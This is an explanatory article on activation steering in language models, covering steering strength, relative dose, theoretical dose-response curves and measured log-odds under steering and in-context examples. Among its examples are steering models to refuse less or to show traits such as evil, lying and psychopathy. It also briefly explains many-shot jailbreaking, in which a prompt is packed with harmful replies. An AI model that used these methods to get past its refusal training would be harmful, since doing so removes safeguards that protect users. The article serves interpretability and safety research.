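# How Steering Strength Changes Language Model Behavior, and Where Steering Breaks Down

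## Steering strength and how its effect is measured

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To compute these probabilities, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Steering adds one fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations. Researchers have used it to make models more or less flattering, more or less likely to refuse requests, and more inclined to talk about weddings.

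The steering strength, written α, is the number that multiplies the steering vector before it is added. Many papers call it the coefficient or the multiplier. If α is too small, the output doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the output becomes repetitive or nonsensical. Between these extremes, the observed effect depends on the model, the behavior, where the vector is added, and what the experimenter chooses to measure.

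### The residual stream and the steering vector

Modern language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process the text one after another. Llama 2 7B Chat, a conversational model from Meta that appears in much of the steering literature, has 32 layers. For every token, a running vector travels up the stack; in this model it is 4,096 numbers long. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running vector is the residual stream. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

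h′ = h + ATTN(LN(h))

h_next = h′ + FFN(LN(h′))

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer. ATTN is the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and FFN is a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. LN is a normalization that rescales the stream to a standard size before each of these steps.

Layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a steering vector added at layer 13 is still there at the top of the stack, along with everything the later layers computed in response. Because of the normalization, later layers respond to the vector's size relative to the rest of the stream, so the same vector has a larger effect when the stream's norm is small.

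To steer, one needs a vector that stands for a behavior. A widely used recipe is the difference of means: average the activations on examples that show the behavior, and subtract the average on examples that do not. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built such a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. They took 1,000 two-option questions, each with one sycophantic answer. They ran the model on every question twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the letter of the other answer, and recorded the residual stream at that letter. Then they averaged the differences over all N questions:

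v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, sycophantic answer) − a(question, other answer)]

where a is the recorded stream at one chosen layer. The question is the same in both runs, so its subject matter largely cancels. What remains is the average difference between a model that has just answered sycophantically and one that has not.

Steering is then a single operation on the stream at that layer:

h ← h + αv

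A positive α adds the behavior, a negative α subtracts it, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues applied steering at every token after the user's prompt. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat a prompt from a user who thought people should eat only dessert at every meal. At layer 13 with α = 2, the model replied that this was a great idea and a fun way to try new desserts. With α = −2, it declined to recommend the diet, saying that desserts are high in sugar, calories and fat.

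Vectors can also come from a single pair of prompts, or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active components. The operation is the same in every case, and so is one of its weaknesses. It makes the same shift on every prompt, however much of the behavior is already there. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) — *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024)

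 makes this criticism of contrastive activation addition: because the method takes no account of the starting level, α alone may not determine the behavior that results.

### Early reports on strength

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which derives a steering vector from one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Much of the work used GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues typically kept the strength, α, below 15 and warned that it "cannot be increased indefinitely". At α = 100, for example, a wedding vector kept the model on the subject of weddings but made its sentences incoherent. In their experience, though, wedding content could increase a great deal before GPT-2-XL began to lose general competence.

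Contrastive activation addition, developed by Panickssery and colleagues, averages over hundreds of pairs, while activation addition uses one. (Many papers cite the contrastive method as Rimsky et al. 2024, after the first author's surname in the conference version.) The team at first tried a wider range of strengths, but limited it because GPT-4 and human readers both judged that larger strengths degraded free-form text. Their main tables report strengths of −1, 0 and +1, and their sample replies use −2 and 2.

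One team used steering strengths up to about 15 on GPT-2-XL, and the other stopped near 2 on Llama 2. The two numbers are on different scales, so we can't conclude from them that GPT-2-XL tolerates seven times as much steering as Llama 2.

### Relative dose

A better unit is the relative dose, written η. It is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at the same layer:

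η = |α| × (length of v) / (typical length of the stream)

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) defines η as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the unsteered residual stream at the layer where the vector is added. If the steering vector has length 5 and α = 2, the added vector has length 10. If the stream's average length is 100, then η = 10/100 = 0.1.

Raw values of α don't carry over between layers because the stream's length grows with depth. In GPT-2-XL it grows by roughly 4.5 percent per layer, or a factor of about 3.7 over thirty layers. In the worked case, if the stream had length 300 at a later layer, the same vector at α = 2 would give η = 0.033, and restoring η to 0.1 would require α = 6.

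Steering coefficients are not comparable between vectors because contrasting examples for different behaviors produce vectors of different lengths. Panickssery and colleagues therefore rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviors, but did not correct for differences between layers. They acknowledged that this could skew their comparison of layers, since they searched for the best layer at one constant strength. Raj also equalizes lengths across behaviors within a layer, and reports η alongside α so that readers can compare steering strengths across layers and models.

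Comparisons between papers face both problems, and papers also differ in where they add the vector. Turner and colleagues calculated that their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, at α = 10 and layer 20, was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream it was added to. By their rough estimate, the vector then made up about 90 percent of the input to the next layers at those positions. Raj, in an experiment on how steering one behavior affects another, set η at 0.20. That is about a fiftyfold difference in relative strength, yet both models remained usable. The difference in positions probably explains much of this, since Turner and colleagues changed only a few tokens at the start of the prompt, while Raj's steering starts at the beginning of the answer. Panickssery and colleagues similarly suspected that adding their own vector at every generated position limits how large it can be before the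 text suffers.

The relative dose η also doesn't reflect the steering vector's direction. Raj compared learned vectors with random vectors of the same length at the same layers. The learned vectors moved the target behavior by an average of 0.124 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, while the random vectors barely moved it. Relative dose measures only the strength of steering, so the effect on behavior has to be measured separately.

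### What researchers plot against strength

A dose-response curve plots a measured effect against the steering strength α. The simplest effect to plot is the probability of a single next token. Turner and colleagues found that, averaged over a large sample of web text, a wedding vector at α = 1 raised the probability of "bride" about fivefold and lowered the probability of "Image" by about 30 percent.

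Few behaviors can be measured by a single word, so researchers often pose two-option questions and record the probability of the answer that shows the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues averaged this probability over 50 questions that they had not used to build the steering vector. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction from humans, the average in Llama 2 13B Chat was 0.45 at α = −1, 0.57 at 0 and 0.83 at +1. Raj divides each option's probability by the combined probability of both, so the two results always sum to one.

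In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) instead measured the share of questions on which the model's answer matched the behavior. This measure is coarser because a question adds nothing to the count when the probability of the matching answer rises from 0.10 to 0.45, but is counted when it rises from 0.45 to 0.55.

Another option is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. This equals the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model computes before converting them to probabilities. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Tan and colleagues (2024) plotted such a logit difference against steering strength.

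Generated text needs a reader, and the reader is usually another language model. The scales vary a good deal:

- Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of the behavior each reply showed on a ten-point scale, and checked a sample of its ratings by hand.
- Raj used a 0–4 scale and hid from the judge which replies came from a steered model, but did not validate the scores against human ratings.
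- Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked for a yes or no on whether the concept was present, over 32 replies to each of 12 prompts, and averaged the answers.

Text can show the target behavior strongly and still be unreadable, so some researchers also score coherence. Hao and colleagues had a judge rate the behavior and coherence of each reply, then multiplied the two scores. Multiplying them tends to produce a rise and fall by itself, because the product peaks somewhere in the middle if the behavior score climbs while coherence drops.

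The remaining measures track how much steering damages the model. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each token of real text, so it rises when the model's predictions get worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues computed it on a million tokens of web text. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. Chat models are no longer tuned to predict ordinary web text, so Hao and colleagues used a variant for them. They collected replies from the unsteered model and measured how unlikely those replies were under the steered model.

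Benchmark accuracy measures abilities that steering was not meant to change, such as knowledge of the school and university subjects in the MMLU test. Papers can report different quantities under the name MMLU. Raj reports accuracy, while Panickssery and colleagues rewrote the questions with two options and reported the average probability of the right one, a scale on which guessing scores 0.5.

### Why the scale shapes the curve

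The choice between probability and log-odds can change the apparent shape of a response completely. If x is the log-odds of one answer over another, and these are the only two answers, its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Imagine a vector that adds exactly 2 to the log-odds for each unit of α, on two prompts with different starting points:

| α | Log-odds, prompt 1 | Probability, prompt 1 | Log-odds, prompt 2 | Probability, prompt 2 |
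|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 2 | 0.88 |

In log-odds, both prompts give a straight line with the same slope. In probability, the response on prompt 1 levels off almost at once, while on prompt 2 it rises slowly at first and then faster. Beyond α = 2 on prompt 1, the vector still has the same effect on the log-odds, but the probabilities alone could suggest that it has stopped working, because they are already close to their maximum. The effect on probability also depends on the starting level, so one unit of α adds 38 percentage points on the first prompt and 10 on the second.

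Log-odds are not always the better choice, because they compare only two answers and ignore everything else the model might produce. If the two answers have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, the log-odds are about 2. If steering damages the model so much that these probabilities fall to 0.0088 and 0.0012, the log-odds are still about 2. Raj's two-option score has the same limitation, since it also depends only on the ratio. Log-odds can therefore follow a perfectly straight line as steering strength increases, even when the model would almost never give either answer.

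Measures of damage have a similar problem. If cross-entropy rises by the same amount with each step in steering strength, perplexity grows by a constant factor, so the same damage can look steady when plotted as cross-entropy and exponential when plotted as perplexity.

Five shapes of response to steering strength recur in the literature. A linear response changes by the same amount for each unit of α. An S-shaped response starts slowly, steepens and then flattens, as the probability of prompt 2 would if the table extended further. On a plateau, more strength produces no further change. An inverted U rises to a peak and then falls. A cliff is a sudden failure over a narrow range of strengths, after weaker steering caused few apparent problems.

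Telling these curve shapes apart takes more measurements than the early papers usually reported. Testing strengths of −1, 0 and +1 shows whether a vector works in both directions, but one value on each side of zero is too few to distinguish a straight line from the first half of an S-shaped curve or the rise toward a peak. Raj's grid has nine values between −2 and 2, which is enough to show a curve bending, but it would miss a sudden drop beyond the last value.

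## Theoretical predictions for rising steering strength

Several of these shapes follow from the arithmetic that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed a language model simple enough to solve exactly, then compared the results with eleven real models. In the simple model, the probability of most single tokens rises and then falls as α grows, while the probability of the steered concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve. The loss on ordinary text curves upward as α moves away from zero in either direction.

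### The simplified model

In this setting a concept is a set of tokens, and the vocabulary consists of non-overlapping concepts of equal size. In the paper's running example of nine tokens, the lowercase letters a, b and c form one concept, the capitals A, B and C another, and the Greek letters α, β and γ a third. A context, meaning the text so far, contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token may come from any concept. In the training data, each token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. For instance, a lowercase e is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

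The unconstrained features model stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a logit for every token. A softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities. The model has no attention or stacked layers. Its features are called unconstrained because training can set each context's vector freely, whereas a transformer has to compute it from the text. Theorists defend this simplification on the grounds that large models are flexible enough to fit almost any training distribution.

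Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. This assumption is harmless for a dataset this simple. Such a model that they trained by gradient descent reached a loss of about 1.3318, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 1.3317.

The steering vector v is the usual difference of means between positive contexts, which belong to the target concept, and an equal number of negative contexts, which do not.

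### How α reweights the tokens

The model computes logits by multiplying h by a fixed matrix, so adding αv to h changes each token's logit in proportion to α. The change per unit of α is the token's average logit over the positive contexts minus its average over the negative ones.

Perfect training lets us replace logits with probabilities. In any one context, a token's logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, and the softmax cancels such constants. The amount that steering adds per unit of α is therefore

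M(z) = [average of log p(z) over positive contexts] − [average of log p(z) over negative contexts]

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the log-odds of token z. It compares one token's probability in two kinds of context, whereas the log-odds of the previous section compare two answers in the same context. Exponentiating the steered logits gives the steered probability:

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(α·M(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(α·M(z′))

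where p(z) is the unsteered probability and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Each unit of α multiplies a token's weight by the same factor, exp(M(z)), and the division makes the weights sum to one again. Given the two-value assumption about the training data, M(z) is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

Four tokens are enough to see what the formula does. Let the target concept be {A, B}, and suppose that the negative contexts give the same probabilities as the unsteered prompt:

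| Token | Unsteered probability | Probability in positive contexts | M(z) | Factor per unit of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.95 | 7.00 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 2.33 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.10 | 0.33 |

At α = 2, the weight of A is 0.05 × 7 × 7 = 2.45. The weights of B, C and D are 0.82, 0.08 and 0.03, and all four sum to 3.38. The steered probability of A is therefore 2.45 / 3.38, or about 0.725. Repeating the calculation at other strengths gives:

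| α | A | B | C | D | Concept {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.563 | 0.405 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.242 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.966 |
| 3 | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

At α = 1 the steered probabilities exactly match those of the positive contexts, because the steering vector is the difference between the two averages. Steering with α > 1 is extrapolation. At α = 3 the model produces A with probability about 0.9, although no context in the training data gave A a probability above 0.35.

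### Why most single tokens rise and then fall

B belongs to the target concept, and steering multiplies its weight by 2.33 at every step. Its probability still falls after α = 1, because A's weight grows three times as fast and probabilities must sum to one.

The general rule comes from differentiating the formula. The rate at which a token's probability changes with α is

p_α(z) × (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current steered probabilities. A token gains probability while its own M is above the average and loses it once the average has passed it. The average always moves upward as α rises, because steering keeps shifting probability toward tokens with a high M. (Its rate of increase is the variance of M under the steered probabilities, which can't be negative.)

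In the four-token case, the average M̄ starts at −0.56 and reaches 0.68 at α = 1. It passes B's value of 0.85 at about α = 1.12, where B's probability peaks at 0.353. M̄ stays below A's value, the highest of the four, so A's probability rises at every strength. D has the lowest M, and its probability falls at every strength. C's probability also peaks, but at a negative strength, near α = −0.9.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the same pattern for any vocabulary that meets their assumptions. Every token's probability has a single peak, except for tokens with the very highest or very lowest M, and every token outside the target concept peaks at a lower α than every token inside it. As α rises, unrelated tokens therefore start to become less likely while the concept's tokens are still becoming more likely. They infer that there should be a "sweet spot" where the concept dominates but the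 probability is not yet concentrated on one or two words. At very large α, all of the probability goes to the tokens with the highest M.

The strength at which B's probability peaks depends on the prompt. If a prompt's unsteered probabilities already look like the α = 2 row of the table, B is past its peak before steering begins, and any positive α makes it less likely. Even in this idealized model, then, no single strength is best for every prompt.

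### Why the concept follows an S-shape

The concept's total probability, F, is the sum of the probabilities of A and B, so probability moving from B to A does not change it. The log-odds of the concept, log(F / (1 − F)), change with α at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. Tokens inside the concept have positive M and tokens outside do not, so this difference is positive at every strength and F always increases with α.

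If that rate were constant, F would follow an exact S-shaped logistic curve. In the four-token case, the rate climbs from about 2.1 at α = 0 toward 2.9 as A displaces B within the concept, so the curve is slightly distorted. The concept's log-odds still rise almost linearly, from −1.39 at α = 0 to 0.85, 3.36 and 6.09 at α = 1, 2 and 3.

For two fixed tokens, the log-odds are exactly linear in α. The log-odds of A against C grow by 1.95 + 0.92 = 2.86 for every unit of α, however strong the steering already is. For two single-token answers, this model therefore predicts the straight log-odds lines that the previous section assumed for illustration.

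Earlier experiments had already shown the S-shape. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) steered chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B toward concepts such as truthfulness, humor and creativity. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the paper found that the presence of a concept in the output followed a hyperbolic tangent of α, which is the logistic curve shifted and rescaled.

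If all of a non-target concept's tokens have a lower M than the rest of the vocabulary, as with {C, D}, its probability falls along a reversed S. A concept with middling M loses probability under both strong positive and strong negative steering. In the nine-token example, if lowercase is the target and the negative contexts come from the capitals, the Greek letters have an M of exactly zero. Strong positive steering moves the probability to the lowercase letters and strong negative steering moves it to the capitals, so the Greek letters lose out either way. The paper's prose describes such concepts as returning to their unsteered probability, but the limit in its theorem is zero. Slides from a talk by Damien Garreau, one of the paper's three authors, correctly describe the curve as a bump.

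### What steering costs near zero

For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive that steering raises cross-entropy by approximately

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½·V·α²

where V is the variance of M over the tokens that the unsteered model predicts, averaged over contexts according to how common they are. The formula has no term proportional to α. A perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum of its cross-entropy, and at a minimum the slope is zero in every direction.

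For the four-token prompt, V is 0.76. Cross-entropy rises by 0.004 at α = 0.1 and by 0.017 at α = 0.2, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase. The concept's probability has already risen from 0.200 to 0.236 at α = 0.1. Near zero, the gain in the concept's probability is proportional to α, while the rise in cross-entropy is proportional to α². This difference is the best theoretical reason to expect a usable range of steering strengths.

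The quadratic formula is accurate only when α is close to zero. At α = 1, the true increase for this prompt is 0.56, while the formula gives 0.38. Von Rütte and colleagues reported a loss proportional to α² in their experiments, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that it was unclear whether they meant this to hold at all strengths.

The paper's conclusion that steering "necessarily degrades global performance" is too strong for real models, since it depends on perfect training. Without that assumption, the slope of cross-entropy at α = 0 is the average M under the model's predictions minus the average M under the actual text. If a model underestimates how often joyful words occur in the text, the slope toward joy is negative, and a little steering would improve its predictions. This improvement should usually be small because a real model is close to the minimum for the text it was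 trained on, but a chat model scored on web pages could be further from the minimum.

### The limit at very high strength

In the simplified model, the loss never stops growing. In the four-token case, its growth rate approaches about 2.5 per unit of α, because the model assigns ever smaller probabilities to C and D, which still occur in the text.

Real transformers behave differently because they normalize the residual stream before computing the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits as

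logits = LN(h + αv + R(α))·Wᵀ

where h is the stream at the steered layer, LN is the final normalization, Wᵀ is the matrix that converts the stream to logits, and R(α) is the sum of everything that the later layers add. R(α) can change with α, but it can't grow without limit, because each later layer normalizes its own input before using it. As α increases, αv eventually outweighs both h and R(α). The final normalization then removes the length of the total and keeps its direction, so the logits approach LN(v)·Wᵀ, or LN(−v)·Wᵀ for negative α.

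This expression no longer depends on the prompt. Once α is large enough, the model produces the same probabilities for every prompt, and increasing α further does not change them. The loss therefore levels off at the value for a model that ignores its input.

The relative dose gives a sense of how quickly this happens. As an illustration, if v is at right angles to everything else in the final stream and αv is as long as the rest, the normalized result has a component of 0.71 along v, where 1 means it points exactly along v. The component is 0.95 when αv is three times as long as the rest and 0.995 when it is ten times as long.

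The limit also explains the kind of text that heavily steered models tend to write. If the same vector dominates at every position, the model draws each new token from the same probability distribution, regardless of the words before it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recorded the most likely next tokens at α = 200. They included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean" for math. The tokens for lying included words related to the topic, such as "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", so a model that repeats them is not telling lies.

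The proof requires adding a nonzero vector at every token position, so it covers methods that steer the whole sequence. It does not cover the activation addition of Turner and colleagues, which changes only a few positions at the start of the prompt. Later positions receive no added vector and can still use information from the rest of the text.

### Tests on real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models: a one-layer network with 9 million parameters that they trained themselves, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3 (the largest with 8 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The twelve concepts included character traits such as evil, joy and sycophancy and topics such as math and medicine. For each concept they had Gemma 3 12B write 500 passages expressing it. The negative examples were either passages expressing the opposite or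 text that the model under test generated from an empty prompt.

The rise and fall of single tokens appeared across models and concepts. It persisted when the researchers built vectors from only ten positive and ten negative examples, and resampling the examples five times changed the curves only moderately. Each plot shows only the eight tokens that are most likely at a single high strength, usually α = 200, so it leaves out any token that peaked early and disappeared. The plots therefore show the pattern among tokens that end up dominant, but they don't show how common it is in the rest of the vocabulary.

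The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M should dominate. This prediction was less accurate. The dominant tokens generally did not have extreme values of M when it was computed from the intermediate layers, where people usually steer. They did have extreme values when M was computed from the final layer, the part of a transformer that most resembles the simplified model.

The cross-entropy results were the clearest. In every model, cross-entropy on the million tokens of web text formed a U around α = 0 and leveled off at large strengths in both directions.

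The curves for how often a concept appeared in the sampled replies, as judged by Gemma 3 12B, were mostly S-shaped. The appendix is more reserved, calling the prediction "partially verified (more often true than false)". Departures from the S-shape were of several kinds:

- Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, and the tokens that dominated there were less often related to the concept.
- Harder concepts such as lying gave messier curves than joy did, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
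- In some cases punctuation such as a dash or a period became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the replies degenerated.
- When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped and rose again.

They traced the dip to the judge. At low strengths the steered replies contained words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of sadness and gibberish that should not count, removed much of the early spike. This explanation is plausible, but they wrote the stricter prompt after seeing the dip, so the improved curve is weaker support for the S-shape than a clean first result would have been. Changing the judge model mattered less than changing its prompt. Three instruction-tuned judges produced similar S-shaped curves, and only a small base model gave unreliable ones.

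A larger concern is that the judge was originally instructed to answer yes if a reply contained any word linked to the concept, even if the sentence made no sense. Under that rule, "happiness laughter happiness" counts as expressing joy, so the curve can stay at its maximum long after the text has become useless. The plateau at high α shows only that the replies still contain words related to the concept. A judge who also required readable sentences could easily have produced an inverted U from the same replies.

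### A different prediction for unrelated concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proved in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that adding the right vector raises the probability of the target concept without changing the probabilities of other concepts, provided that they are causally separable from the target, meaning that each can vary independently of the other. Gender and language are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be switched to both French and Russian. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) notes that this result motivates an ideal in which steering has no unintended effects.

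Taimeskhanov and colleagues say their result disagrees slightly with Park's, and suspect that different assumptions and a different definition of concept probability explain it. The main difference is that their concepts divide up the vocabulary, so if the share of {A, B} rises from 0.20 to 0.70, the share of everything else has to fall from 0.80 to 0.30. Park's concepts overlap. Suppose that "king" and "roi" each have a probability of 0.40 and "queen" and "reine" each have 0.10, and that steering toward the feminine multiplies the weight of "queen" and "reine" by four. All four words then have a probability of 0.25. The feminine share rises from 0.20 to 0.50, while the French share stays at 0.50.

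Both results come from the same reweighting. Park's model also multiplies a context vector by a vector for each word, so adding a steering vector multiplies each word's weight by an exponential factor, as in the formula above. Park's theorem amounts to "king" and "roi" receiving the same factor. It concerns the probability of "roi" given that the answer is one of those two words, which can stay fixed even if both become rare.

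Whether a real vector meets this condition depends on how researchers build it. Park and colleagues define theirs using pairs of contexts that differ only in the target concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", and they acknowledge that such pairs are hard to find. A difference of means over ordinary text also picks up any other differences between the two sets of text. If the French examples are mostly about men, the vector for French will also carry some masculinity. Park's constant line is therefore expected for a clean vector and a truly independent concept, and some drift is likely otherwise. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also note that concepts nearly at right angles to the steering vector may remain unchanged, as in Park's experiments, while entangled concepts may change.

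Even Park's ideal vector would increase cross-entropy. The increase depends on the variance of M over all tokens, which is zero only if steering multiplies every token's probability by the same factor and so changes nothing. A vector that changes only gender, for example, still makes the model worse at predicting the gender of words in ordinary text.

### What the assumptions leave out

The simplified model's least realistic assumption is that a concept is a set of tokens. This is reasonable for capital letters and tolerable for math, but sycophancy is a relation between an answer and what the user believes, which no list of words captures. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely correspond to sets of tokens and that real contexts mix several concepts. Von Rütte and colleagues found a case where this matters, a concept of appropriateness that meant complying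 with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. Simple classifiers detected it in the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat with about 90 percent accuracy, but no setting they tried elicited it, because steering did not separate it from plain compliance. The simplified model cannot represent a concept that is detectable in the activations but cannot be steered toward.

It also leaves out the computation between the steered layer and the output. In the formula, each token's M(z) is the same on every prompt and at every strength. In a transformer, the later layers respond to the changed stream, and *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) observes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activations it is added to and on the computation that follows. A vector can therefore raise a token's probability on one prompt and lower it on another for reasons the formula leaves out.

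Later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces, and steering moves activations outside that range. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering with a difference-of-means vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. Accounts based on the activation manifold hold that a response can flatten or break down when activations leave their usual region. The simplified model gives no reason to expect this, because its output is an equally well-behaved function of any vector.

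The theory describes only one next token after a fixed context. When a steered model writes a paragraph, each token becomes part of the context for the next, so early mistakes can cause later ones. None of the theorems covers this feedback, although nearly everything users would notice about a steered model happens over many tokens.

The theorems describe the shape of each curve but do not give the value of α at which it bends. That value depends on the size of M, and therefore on the vector's length, the layer and the model. After rescaling their vectors to a standard length, the researchers looked for the dominant tokens at α = 2,000 instead of 200. They suggest using the theory to narrow the search by finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then looking below it for the strongest effect within a fixed loss budget. Both steps still require running the model at many strengths.

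## Measured answer probabilities, from linear response to plateau

In theory, the log-odds between two fixed answers rise linearly with the steering strength α. Researchers can test this without a judge by reading the probabilities of both answers directly from the model at each strength. Measured log-odds rise almost linearly at low strengths, but at higher strengths the curve bends and then either levels off or falls.

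### Steering as a change of starting point

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied steering together with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a behavior from examples in its prompt. They asked models 1,000 Yes-or-No questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" for each of five traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The trait-matching answer was Yes for half of the questions and No for the other half, so a model that always said Yes would score 0.5.

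Bigelow and colleagues placed 0 to 128 earlier exchanges before each question, with every answer in them matching the trait. Enough such examples will make a chat model adopt a trait that its developers trained it to deny. In many-shot jailbreaking, for example, a user fills a long prompt with harmful replies until the model continues the pattern. The team combined 25 example counts with 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10, steering by adding a difference-of-means vector at one layer. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the trait-matching answer over 100 randomly drawn prompts.

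Their formula for the result comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis before the evidence by how much better the hypothesis explains the evidence than its rival does. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log-odds = b + γ·N^k + a·α

Here b is the starting level for a question with no examples or steering, N is the number of examples, γ and k set how much the examples count, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. Bigelow and colleagues raise N to a power k below 1 because earlier studies had found that each extra example adds less than the one before. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N.

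The steering term assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction in the residual stream, and that a logistic classifier can detect the concept along that direction. Moving the stream a given distance along the direction then adds the same amount to the classifier's log-odds for every prompt. Bigelow and colleagues interpret a shift that doesn't depend on the prompt as a change in the model's prior, meaning its belief before any evidence.

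The softmax in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues also makes the log-odds of two fixed tokens linear in α, so linearity does not depend on the Bayesian interpretation. It is more informative that the formula's terms add, which means a unit of steering has the same effect on the log-odds after 64 examples as after none.

### Why small changes can flip the answer

Suppose that b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1.5 and k = 0.5. These values are made up, but they show how the formula behaves. The probability of the trait-matching answer is then:

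| Examples in the prompt | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.9997 | 0.99995 |

The log-odds rise by exactly 2 per unit of α in every row, but the effect of α = 1 on the probability varies. It adds less than two percentage points for a question with no examples, 38 points after 16 examples and almost nothing after 64.

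The answer flips where the log-odds cross zero. Solving the formula for N gives the number of examples needed at each strength:

N* = [−(a·α + b) / γ]^(1/k)

In the made-up case, this crossover takes 16 examples without steering, about 7 at α = 1, and about 2 at α = 2. Steering against the trait at α = −1 raises it to about 28. Bigelow and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of behavior a phase boundary. They suggest that predicting it could matter for safety, since a model might change abruptly once a prompt passes some length. The formula is continuous, though, and the change looks sudden only because log-odds are converted to probabilities.

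### How well the straight line predicts

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four parameters separately for each trait and model. They tested the fit by leaving out three neighboring strengths at a time and predicting the results at those strengths from the rest. On Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of r = 0.98 over the five traits. The predicted and measured crossover points correlated at r = 0.97 in Llama and, in the other two models of similar size, at 0.91 (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 0.97 (Gemma 2 9B).

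The formula also worked outside the original setting. Its predictions correlated with held-out probabilities at 0.98 in Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the traits after only a few examples, and at 0.96 in a task where the model had to learn scrambled sentiment labels for financial sentences. The correlation was lower, 0.87, for traits that models readily endorse, such as an interest in science.

These results are strong but somewhat weaker evidence for linearity than the correlations suggest. Leaving out three neighboring strengths mostly tests interpolation, because the fit usually includes strengths on both sides of the gap. The correlations also compare probabilities, which barely change near 0 and 1, so the log-odds could be far from linear there without lowering r.

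Averaging is another complication, because the team fitted the average probability over 100 prompts, and the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds. For example, the two prompts from the earlier illustration start at log-odds of 0 and −4, and each gains 2 per unit of α. Their average probability is 0.26 at α = 0, 0.50 at α = 1 and 0.74 at α = 2. The log-odds of these averages are −1.05, 0 and 1.05, so the slope appears to be about half its true value for either prompt. A model can therefore fit the averages well even if individual prompts respond more steeply, or quite differently from one another. Bigelow and colleagues note that their model fits averages better than raw data.

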